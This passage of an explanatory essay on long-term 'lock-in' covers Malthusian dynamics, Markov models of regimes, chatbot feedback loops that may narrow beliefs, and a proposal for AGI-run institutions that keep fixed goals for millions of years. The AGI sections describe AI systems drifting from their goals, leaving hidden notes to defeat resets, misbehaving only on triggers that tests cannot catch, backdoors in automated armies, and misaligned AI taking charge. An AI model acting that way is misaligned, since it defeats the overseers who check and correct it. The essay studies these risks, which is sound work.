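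The income figures, from the economic historian Angus Maddison, may have the opposite problem. The lowest income is about $400 in all three years, which looks more like an assumed minimum than a measurement. If Maddison assumed that most people lived near subsistence, his figures would show little effect of technology even if there was one. To address this, Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries that shared the same figure, and the effects on income remained small. But reweighting can't correct guesses that are wrong in the same direction.

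England has much better records, and they suggest a looser version of the pattern. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and finds that plagues caused large swings in real wages by changing the population, as the model predicts. But it also finds that population growth pulled wages down so weakly that they could stay away from their supposed fixed level for long periods, even before the Industrial Revolution. Income was probably confined to a range rather than held at one level.

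### How the pattern ended

Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England before 1600. Productivity then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and, according to the 2021 version of their paper, by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Land also became less important in production, since a factory can employ twice as many people without needing twice as much land. In the numerical example, doubling the number of workers cuts income per worker by 29% when α is 0.5, but by only 7% when α is 0.1.

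Bostrom (2009) argues that Malthus's predictions failed because the economy grew faster and the population grew more slowly than Malthus expected, and notes that fertility has fallen dramatically in rich countries. At the time, the world's population was growing by just over 1% a year, while its economy had grown by about 3% a year for three decades. At those rates, income per person doubles roughly every 35 years.

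Ashraf and Galor suggest that changes within the Malthusian economy helped to end it. While income per person hardly moved, population and technology each spurred the other's growth, until technology was improving fast enough for economies to escape. Any dynamic lock-in faces a similar risk of ending without anyone attacking it, because the things that are free to change may include the ones that keep the pattern in place.

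### A goal pursued by changing means

Nobody chose the Malthusian pattern or defended it when it began to fail. By contrast, someone with power and a fixed goal can keep changing policies to overcome obstacles. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, wanted a larger population. In 1966 his government banned most abortions, and the birth rate nearly doubled the next year. As people found ways round the ban, births fell again, so the regime pursued the same goal by other means, including taxes on the childless and compulsory gynaecological examinations at workplaces.

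A fixed goal can also lead a government to rebuild almost everything else. After 1868 Japan's new leaders, many of them samurai, adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army". Within ten years they had abolished the lords' domains, ordered a national system of schools, introduced conscription, and ended the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. Japan's institutions showed very little lock-in during this period, but the aim of matching the Western powers explains most of the changes.

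The two kinds of dynamic lock-in need different remedies. Cheap contraception is enough to weaken a Malthusian pattern, because nothing in the mechanism acts to restore it. But a ruler who wants more births can ban contraception, so reformers have to change his mind or remove him. Romania's new government legalised abortion within days of overthrowing Ceaușescu in December 1989.

### Competition that fixes the direction of change

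Competition can have much the same effect as a fixed goal even if no competitor has that goal. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that spend time on art, friendship or play have fewer resources left for making copies than minds that only work. In another scenario, minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient standard modules until nobody is conscious, though complex economic activity continues. Technology and organisation could keep advancing in both scenarios, but always towards whatever multiplies fastest.

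A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to end up with almost all of a society's wealth. Suppose 1% of the wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything and grow 3% richer each year, while everyone else spends more on enjoyment and grows 2% richer. The first group will own half of all wealth after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. Nobody has taken anything from the others, who are far richer than when they started. Whether they can go on living as they like depends on whether the first group can use its wealth to outbid or conquer them. If property is secure and easy to defend, a shrinking share may do them little harm.

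Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which ways of life succeed, such as a tax on minds that do nothing but copy themselves. Such a policy would need something like his singleton.

Competition can also take a very long time to lock anything in. Bostrom points out in his 2009 paper that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, since the number of children we want is not the number that would spread our genes most widely. This leaves some doubt about whether the Malthusian pattern has ended for good. If 1% of people belonged to families that doubled in size every generation while the rest of the population stayed constant, those families would become the majority in about seven generations. This assumes that all their children would want equally large families, but many would probably choose smaller ones, as the descendants of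 large families have often done.

### Fixed points, cycles and closed sets

Mathematics has names for the ways a process can settle. A fixed point is a state that leads only to itself, like 200 workers who each earn 10. A cycle is a series of states that repeats in the same order, like boom and bust. A closed set is a group of states that a process can enter but never leave, though it may keep moving between them forever in no particular order. Fixed points and cycles are special cases of closed sets.

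In his Forethought essay, MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. That image describes a fixed point. A closed set is more like a valley where a ball keeps rolling around but can't get out.

We can show how this works with a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state. Suppose a country can have four kinds of government: a left-wing or right-wing party that governs after free elections, or the army or a revolutionary party ruling without them. The table gives the chance of each government in the next five-year term.

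| Now in power | Left next | Right next | Army next | Revolutionaries next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Right | 45% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Army | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Revolutionaries | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The army and the revolutionaries form a closed set, meaning that once either takes power, free elections never return. Each term, there is a 5% chance that free elections end, so they last 20 terms, or a hundred years, on average. After that, the army and the revolutionaries replace each other about once every 19 years, and over a long period the army is in power a third of the time.

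In this country, the end of elections has a permanent effect, but who ended them hardly matters after a generation. If the army takes over first, it has a 34% chance of being in power 25 years later. If the revolutionaries take over first, the army's chance is 33%.

In real countries, the chance of leaving dictatorship is rarely exactly zero. Suppose either dictatorship had a 0.1% chance each term of giving way to free elections. A spell of dictatorship would then last 5,000 years on average, and the country would spend about 98% of its history under one. The set would no longer be closed, so the lock-in would not be permanent in principle, but this would make little difference to anyone living there. A historian who had watched for a few centuries couldn't tell this country from one where the chance was zero.

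### When the idea becomes empty

If constant change counts as a fixed feature, every changing society is in dynamic lock-in and the term is meaningless. A reasonable test is whether the fixed feature lets us predict which changes will not happen. The claim that a society always changes fails this test because it rules out only a lack of change. An example that passes is the claim that a country will be ruled by either the army or the revolutionaries, which rules out free elections and would be disproved by one fair vote.

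The excluded changes also have to be ones that could otherwise have happened. No society will ever have a citizen who doesn't need energy, but that is because of physics, not the society's history. In the Markov example, free elections were possible, since the country had them before it lost them.

Claims about fixed goals often fail the test because people infer the goal from what happened. If a state that conquers its neighbours is seeking power, and so is a state that makes peace to save its strength, then the claim that states seek power rules out nothing. The claim about Ceaușescu does better, since a government set on more births should not make abortion easier while births are falling. Claims about competition can have the same weakness. "The fittest will survive" is empty if "the fittest" means whoever survives, but Bostrom's argument implies that pleasures that use a lot of resources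 will become rarer unless they help people compete or someone protects them.

The Malthusian claim passes the test because it rules out a lasting rise in ordinary incomes from better technology as long as parents keep having more children when their incomes rise. It is also specific enough for historians to argue about when it stopped being true. Bouscasse and colleagues find that rapid population growth was still holding down wages in England in the early nineteenth century, two hundred years after productivity began to rise.

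## Chatbots and the narrowing of beliefs

Some researchers think chatbots could trap people's beliefs without anyone planning it, just as nobody chose the Malthusian pattern. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from human writing. People talk to it and may adopt some of what it tells them. Their later writing and feedback help to train the next version, which may return the same beliefs to more people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change, without any ruler or enforcement. Their evidence that this is happening is much weaker than their argument that it could.

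### How a belief comes back stronger

In one mathematical model, a group of people estimate a quantity, and each person keeps taking imperfect measurements of it. They tell a chatbot what they believe, and it combines their answers and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they said earlier, so they count their own evidence again. The chatbot then learns their strengthened beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

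Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own. A report that has reached the chatbot goes out to all n people and comes back from all of them, so each round trip multiplies its weight by

n × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the exact truth if this number is above 1. If the number is 1 or less, the group is certain to get there eventually. The table shows what happens to one old report among 100 people.

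| Weight each side gives the other | Multiplier per round trip | Weight after five round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,024 |

In the last row, a measurement that arrives five round trips late is always outweighed by about a thousand to one. So chance errors in the first few reports determine the group's final belief, much as the first few drivers determine the outcome on Arthur's island. Each person's own measurements still average out to the truth over time, but people eventually give them almost no weight.

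However, "false" here only means not exactly right. If 100 people each misjudge a distance by about 10 metres in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by about 1 metre, and the loop would lock in an error of roughly that size. The answer might still be good enough to use, although the group would be far too confident in it.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. This depends on the weights staying the same as the group grows. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions to consider. If the chatbot gives each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the multiplier is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. That is a much stronger condition, though some people may meet it on some subjects.

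The loop also depends on nobody noticing that the evidence is old. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models that can make the same mistake by treating several reports of one observation as separate confirmations. They trained the models to use information about where each report came from. After a report had passed through eight steps, the trained models' beliefs had drifted 89–91% less than those of models without this training. The mistake is therefore avoidable when that information is available, but ordinary conversation usually doesn't provide it.

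### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues tested whether opinions would behave like the numbers in the model by having the language model GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an "authority" that saw the group's beliefs and advised each person. The topics were four disputed claims from an internet forum, including the claim that the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Another language model scored each belief from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, the simulated people began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Each of the four topics ended near either 0.9 or 0.1.

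The instructions made this outcome likely. They described the authority as an expert and the simulated people as keen to update their views. They also required an unambiguous stance in under ten words and ruled out calling the issue complex. One simulated person thought Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy, but immediately agreed that her resilience justified staying on the Court after the authority praised it. No new evidence entered the discussion, and the simulated people had no other sources. The result shows that very deferential agents can converge on an extreme view, but real people may not defer so readily.

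### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT. The version they used has 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked mostly like automated use. They then used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch.

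The main measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the branches are usually large, the messages cover very different subjects. The score runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hypothesis also predicts a faster decline after each update, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates that could be tested, one to GPT-4 and two to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Five other measures gave broadly similar results for the GPT-4 update and the first GPT-3.5 Turbo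 update, but for the second GPT-3.5 Turbo update only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall.

In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues describe these changes as "sudden but sustained drops". But their method tests for a kink, a date on which the slope of the trend changes, so a significant result could mean that diversity began to decline slightly faster. They plot the changes but do not give their size in the text.

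A separate analysis gives a better idea of how large the change was. It followed the most active 1% of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure, and controlled for each person's usual diversity and for time. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On those two, each update was associated with a fall of about 0.1, roughly a seventh of the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. The six measures cover overlapping sets of conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

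### Other explanations for the falls

The people using chatbots and what they used them for were changing quickly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The population's habits changed about three times as much as those of individual users, mainly because newcomers behaved differently. In a longer version of WildChat, the share of conversations asking for a piece of text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% by August 2024, while the share asking simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Such a shift could change which moral and political concepts appear in conversations even if nobody's opinions changed.

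Qiu and colleagues reply that such influences usually change smoothly, so they should not change the slope of the trend on the date of an update. This defence is reasonable, but Qiu and colleagues admit that the method can mistake other events for the effect of an update, and they are not certain why the falls occurred. An update can also change what a model does well, and so what people ask it to do. This change in tasks could explain the results for individual users, which the arrival of new users can't.

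Even if the updates caused the falls, the loop might not have caused them. According to OpenAI, the training data for every version of GPT-3.5 Turbo ends in September 2021, more than a year before it released ChatGPT. Two of the three updates therefore probably involved little training on writing that chatbots had already shaped, though later feedback from users could still have influenced the updates.

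The argument also assumes that WildChat users resemble users of GPT in general, since OpenAI may not have trained its models on these particular conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents very active users and has many conversations that look automated. They compared it with Copilot, so their findings don't show how well WildChat represents ChatGPT, but they do make the assumption harder to accept.

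Writing style is a less likely explanation, because the measure uses concepts rather than wording. However, other studies find the clearest narrowing in wording. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 7,955 WildChat users from April 2023 to May 2024. Within about five conversations, the average user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests, though they kept bringing new tasks. Different users did not converge on the same phrasing. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again, which suggests that a new model can disrupt habits as well as reinforce them.

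In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), Burtch similarly found that the code in programming contest entries had become more alike in its wording, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), however, reports that when a language model rewrites people's text, the result can argue for entirely different conclusions. If the writers accept those changes, their published views will converge whatever they privately believe.

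### Whether the influence lasts

No direct replication of the WildChat result seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most relevant newer experiment is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which measured people's values after they had used one of three commercial chatbots as a thinking partner. Compared with a control group, the chatbot users moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal concerns, mainly their own success and status. The difference had almost vanished by the end of the next task. Although the users moved in a common direction, the experiment detected no convergence in their values.

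A study of one short conversation is a poor test of how years of daily use affect beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that conversations with manipulative chatbots changed beliefs among 1,035 participants, but it measured those beliefs only immediately afterwards. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. This suggests that a chatbot's influence can last, although in this case it weakened firmly held beliefs.

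A lasting change could still be easy to reverse. The company that runs a chatbot can retrain it and so change its answers for every user, much as the Swedish government could move every driver at once. Users can also switch to another chatbot, though this would help little if all chatbots gave the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they often do. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed only two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this example after collecting 750 new metaphors from 15 models. It also points out that the original study collected no human answers, so we don't know whether those would have been much more varied.

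A shared chatbot could make people more alike without learning anything from them. If everyone's opinion moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the same fixed point each month, about 12% of the original differences remain after 20 months. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models the convergence of writing styles, therefore separates the question of whether people share a model from the question of whether the model learns from what they write. Growing similarity is evidence that the chatbot influences people, but it doesn't by itself show a feedback loop, in which the chatbot also learns from them.

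### Similar beliefs and locked-in beliefs

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs reaches a "dominant and persistent position". In their mathematical model, they use a stricter definition, the "irreversible" entrenchment of a belief. In a summary for general readers, they call the widespread entrenchment of false or harmful beliefs "value lock-in", although a false belief about a fact need not involve anyone's values.

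Their measure of diversity records which subjects people mention, not which side they take, so it does not show that any belief is dominant. If everyone discussed only abortion, the score would be very low even if half wanted to ban it and half did not. A year of data also does not show persistence, because the definition in *Here Are The Pathways* requires stability for centuries or longer. Even an economist who thinks in decades would consider one year very short.

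The definition based on narrowed uncertainty fits the mathematical model well. At first, nobody could predict which estimate the group would settle on, but once the early reports dominate, almost no other outcome is possible. However, less variety among people today doesn't necessarily mean fewer possible futures. Suppose nearly everyone adopts whichever of ten opinions their chatbot favours, and each new version favours one of the ten at random. Nearly everyone would agree each year, but each opinion would still have about a 10% chance of being the popular one in a decade. Lock-in can also occur without uniformity, as it would if two religions each kept half the population for a thousand years.

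The WildChat result is therefore at most evidence of homogenisation in the subjects people raised on one website. It could be an early stage of lock-in if the loop caused it and the narrowing continued, but the data can't establish either. Later papers vary in how cautiously they discuss lock-in. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites Qiu and colleagues for the claim that algorithms can create cultural lock-in, while *Martingale Score* (2025) says only that feedback loops may cause the collective lock-in of false beliefs.

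Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users, and note that AI companies could run larger trials on their own services. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to track participants' actual opinions for years, show participants good evidence against those opinions, and check whether the opinions lasted after participants stopped using the chatbot.

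## The proposal for an institution run by artificial general intelligence

The companies that run today's chatbots can probably retrain them to undo whatever the chatbots have fixed in people's beliefs. Finnveden and colleagues instead consider AI designed to keep the same goals whatever happens later, though they don't recommend building it. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

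The institution's goal might be to keep a ban on certain weapons, to have people revere a particular religion, or to have all major decisions made democratically. The institution would have to store a detailed statement of its goal, have AGI systems pursue that goal without drifting from it, and stop anyone or anything else from destroying the arrangement. The systems would not need to be smarter than humans.

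### Storing a goal for a million years

Writing preserves words better than it preserves what the writers meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they had never heard of. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a mind, which could be a working computer copy of a human brain or an AI system that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. When a new question came up, the institution would start the stored mind and ask it.

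The main everyday danger to stored data is random damage, such as a 0 turning into a 1. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a human brain would take about 100 terabytes to store. Suppose, very pessimistically, that each copy of each bit has a 1% chance of flipping every year, and that the institution compares the copies once a year. With three copies, about 0.03% of the bits would go wrong each year. With 41 copies, the chance of any error in the 100 terabytes over a million years would be less than one in five billion. More efficient codes can achieve similar reliability with far less storage.

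This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every copy in the building, so the institution would also have to keep copies far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Keeping the systems loyal while they learn

Error correction protects an AGI's goal against damage, but not against changes caused by learning. An AGI that runs a police force has to keep learning new facts, and its goal could shift as a result even if the hardware makes no errors. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that the same may be true of AGI. If so, this shift would be harder to prevent than if the goal sat in a separate file that learning never changed. The concepts in the goal could also shift. For example, a system built to protect democracy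 might gradually come to understand "democracy" differently.

The institution can restart a system from its original copy as often as it likes, which removes the drift that builds up through experience. But a newly restarted system has no information about recent history and can't do a complicated job. Experienced systems would therefore do much of the work, while less experienced ones checked that work for signs of disloyalty. For the most important decisions, the institution would bring back the originals and give them only the information they needed.

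Even that information could change an original's mind, perhaps because of the order in which it heard the arguments. Majority votes reduce this danger. If eleven originals hear about the case in different ways, and each has a 10% chance of going wrong for unrelated reasons, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. If they all go wrong for the same reason, such as a misleading argument in every briefing, the chance stays at 10% however many vote.

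An institution could guard against such shared errors by keeping its systems away from whatever caused them. Finnveden and colleagues say that it could stop philosophical enquiry, or in the extreme case halt all technological and social change, so that its systems never encountered a case the founders hadn't considered. Static lock-in is therefore easier to secure than dynamic lock-in, but a civilisation that stopped inventing things too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

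All of these methods assume that the original systems have the right goal. Getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and it has no agreed solution. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and founders might accept a system that mostly shared their values. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to examine its own. A country still racing against rivals would lack that last advantage and have to solve a harder problem.

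### Surviving disasters and enemies

Ord estimated that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If that risk never changed, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of escaping such a disaster for a million years, so the institution would need to be hardier than humanity is now. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. Machines that run on nuclear power or stored energy don't need harvests, and they can't catch human diseases.

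Protection against people also requires uncontested military and economic dominance, which the argument assumes the institution already has, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create and arm it. The institution would then have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space it didn't control.

In the most extreme version short of replacing the population, a loyal AGI would watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues reported that in 2022, renting chips with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people round the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce the cost to about 7% of that output. They cite estimates that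 computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage when power is so centralised. Aliens are the clearest exception to the argument, because they might be stronger than the institution when it first met them. Hanson expects such competition in roughly a billion years, which would prevent anything from lasting forever but still allow a very long lock-in.

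### How long, and with what confidence

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and protection solid. They are less certain that AGI systems could stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that lists every possible source of drift and rules each one out.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do this by stagnating, but they don't give a probability. They think a society that is stable for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible if it doesn't meet aliens, and that the case for a probability of at least 20% is fairly robust. To last that long, an institution would have to travel to other stars, so it could not stop all technological progress now. It might also face physical events that nobody has ever observed, since the universe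 is only about 13 billion years old.

All these probabilities assume that people have AGI, enough time to make it loyal, and uncontested dominance. They are estimates of whether people could then build such an institution, not of whether anyone will. Someone who is 90% sure that it is feasible, but sees only a 5% chance that a group will get into a position to build it and then try, should put the probability of this kind of lock-in at 4.5%. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution whose goal they could not later change.

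Even if every condition held, the institution's subjects would face a hard lock-in, but it would be permanent in practice rather than in principle. The institution would very probably last, but its systems could still make mistakes, and it would end when it ran out of usable energy.

### Loyalty to a text or to a person

The goals of the AI systems determine what the institution locks in. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to lock in a constitution. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, then either lets the AGI run the country or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original to check that later systems are still loyal. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of the founders James Madison and Alexander Hamilton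 and ask what they meant.

If the constitution required an election every four years, the elections could continue for a million years while parties, presidents and voters' beliefs all changed. This is institutional lock-in, but it works by keeping the AGI's goal and its control over armed force fixed. Hodgson argued that rules work because people form habits around them, but a constitution that an AGI enforced with an army could last even if nobody had those habits and every citizen hated it.

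In MacAskill's example, Stalin copies himself into every key post. One man would keep power, and his aims would last if the copies didn't change, but he could rewrite any law whenever he liked. Copies of one person can also come into conflict because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people want some things for themselves, such as their own happiness. The constitution doesn't have this weakness. An AI system trained to serve one particular Stalin would probably be more reliable than a faithful copy who wanted to be the one in charge.

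| What the AI systems serve | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A constitution that requires elections | The rules, and the systems' goal of enforcing them | Office-holders, citizens' values and ordinary laws |
| One ruler's orders | Who rules | The ruler's aims, policies and laws |
| Nothing separate, because copies of the ruler fill every key post | Who rules, and his aims if the copies don't drift | Laws and methods |
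| A treaty between two countries | The terms of the treaty | Anything in either country that the treaty doesn't cover |

In MacAskill's treaty example, two countries could each design their military and police systems to obey the treaty, provided that each could check the other's systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such an agreement could continue indefinitely even if both countries came to regret it. Two governments could thus freely create a hard lock-in for themselves.

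A constitution could instead deliberately leave some things open. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill warned that trying to lock in today's best guesses forever could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. Citizens could correct such errors if the AGI had to accept amendments, but an error in the amendment rule itself might be impossible to correct.

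### Ruling without human supporters

Rebellions have often brought down regimes from within, and Finnveden and colleagues divide them into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters such as the army lead the rebellion or decline to stop it. In the second, the rebels win even though those supporters resist. If AI systems did all the essential work and stayed loyal, the ruler would have no human supporters who could desert. If those systems were also far stronger than the population, an uprising could not succeed either.

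Suppose a dictator relies on twenty commanders, each with an independent 0.5% chance per year of overthrowing him. His yearly risk is about 9.5%, and he has less than a 1% chance of lasting fifty years. If he replaces them with twenty copies of one AI system, and the copies have a 0.5% chance per year of turning against him together, his chance of lasting fifty years rises to 78%.

If the AI copies serving a ruler turned against him, they would all do so at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could seize an automated army through hidden instructions, a backdoor in the software or a cyberattack. A ruler who no longer depends on his officers may therefore depend on a few engineers instead, at least until AI systems can replace the engineers too.

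Removing a ruler's need for supporters would do more to keep the ruler in power than removing old age. According to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. They also cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The two claims are compatible because Sandberg's is about power and Caplan's is about values. Ageing may end few dictatorships, but a dictatorship may still change its aims mainly when its leader dies.

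In the historical cases, power, institutions and values could change separately partly because rulers needed other people. Chinese emperors needed trained officials, and southern planters needed workers. Those people had their own interests and beliefs, so rulers had to make concessions to them. A ruler with a loyal automated state could change the law without asking judges to accept it, and could enforce a creed that no human official believed. A single decision about what the AI systems serve could then settle who rules, under what rules and for what purpose. The three would still be distinct, because the founders could choose to fix only one of them.

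### Doubts about stability over such long periods

Hanson doubts that long life keeps values stable, even in software, which never ages but "consistently rots". Programs often stop working properly because the systems around them change. He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate part that learning can't affect.

The proposal doesn't need such a separation because it relies on resets and supervision. Rot is a more serious problem. An original that never changes will understand a changing world less and less well, but each update to help it keep up could also make its goal drift. The institution could avoid this by preventing the world from changing. The objection is therefore stronger if civilisation keeps growing than if it stagnates, and so stronger against the claim that the institution could last trillions of years than against the claim that it could last millions.

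*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, reports a broader objection by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He compares permanent control of AGI to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever made would have to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, which no complex system has done. Mathematical proofs of a program's behaviour can't give complete certainty either, especially if the program can modify itself.

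This is a good argument against a guarantee, but Finnveden and colleagues claim only a high probability. Their institution can survive bugs if other systems detect and correct them before the damage is fatal. Yampolskiy also argues that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, which is more troubling for their proposal. A system that had drifted might leave instructions where its restarted version would find them, so the reset would not remove the drift. To prevent this, supervisors would have to check everything the systems could read or write, as well as the systems themselves.

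Even if Yampolskiy is right, ordinary human politics might not continue. Finnveden and colleagues think if people build powerful AGI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up in charge. They leave open whether those systems could create stable institutions of their own.

Testing cannot easily rule out unknown sources of drift. Testers could put an AI system through thousands of simulated crises, but some situations are almost impossible to simulate even though the system could easily recognise them. For example, a system could misbehave only after seeing the factors of a particular enormous number, which it could check quickly but the testers could not compute. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also examining the system's internal computations and supervising it whenever something unprecedented happens. These precautions would help, but as with constitutions, no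 test of practical length could directly show that the yearly risk was low enough for a million years of stability.

Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and said he had no in-depth technical report to support it. He thought advanced technology could greatly reduce disruption from ageing, population change and natural disasters, but was less sure that it would stop governments from attacking one another. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail about ageing, disasters and drift. They deal with military competition mostly by assuming that one institution is already dominant, so this part of the argument, which worried Karnofsky most, is still the least well supported.

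Some newer work suggests values could become locked in without anyone planning it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments which let AGI allocate resources will build in the values of the time, and that systems built with the values of 2026 could still be acting on them in 2050, after people's views have changed. Finnveden and colleagues also think stability could arise with little effort, for instance if nothing important remained to be invented, people lived indefinitely, and AI systems could serve any goal equally well. But the 2050 example covers only 24 years, and the lock-in would be soft as long as governments could still retrain their systems.

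## Agreement reached by reflection and agreement that is enforced

An institution run by loyal AGI could keep a society's values fixed even if everyone in it came to hate them. Values could also last because people kept examining them and agreeing with them. Suppose three societies have had the same law banning inheritance for ten thousand years. In the reflective society, people argued about inheritance for centuries, concluded that it was unfair, and still publish the best arguments for allowing it. In the enforced society, police listen to private conversations and imprison anyone who defends inheritance. In the designed society, engineers choose every child's preferences before birth and include a strong dislike of inheritance.

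### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill hope for something like the reflective society. According to *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes *The Precipice* at length, Ord wants humanity to first make itself safe from permanent catastrophe, then hold a "Long Reflection", and only then start achieving its potential.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints two interviews in which MacAskill explains the idea. He starts from Aristotle, who worked hard at ethics and still defended slavery, and infers that people today probably make equally deep mistakes. He imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before settling other stars. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is equivalent to seven hours of an eighty-year life. In the other interview he suggests a million years. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*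 (Hanson, 2021), which attacks the proposal, quotes a summary in which the proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

MacAskill wants "as little locked in as possible" during this time. He thinks people should commit only to things that look good on almost any view, such as knowing more facts and being better at empathy, and not even to one method of moral reasoning. AI systems could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgements to humans, at least at first. *For A Deep Reflection*, a more recent defence of the idea, relies more on AI. It argues that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand, so nobody would have to halt progress for long.

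In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to get the results of reflection without waiting for people to reflect. According to LessWrong's entry of the same name, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", then look for the desires on which these predictions converge. An older version of the entry says the two main problems are that nobody knows how to write such a program and that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

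### Ord's three dystopias

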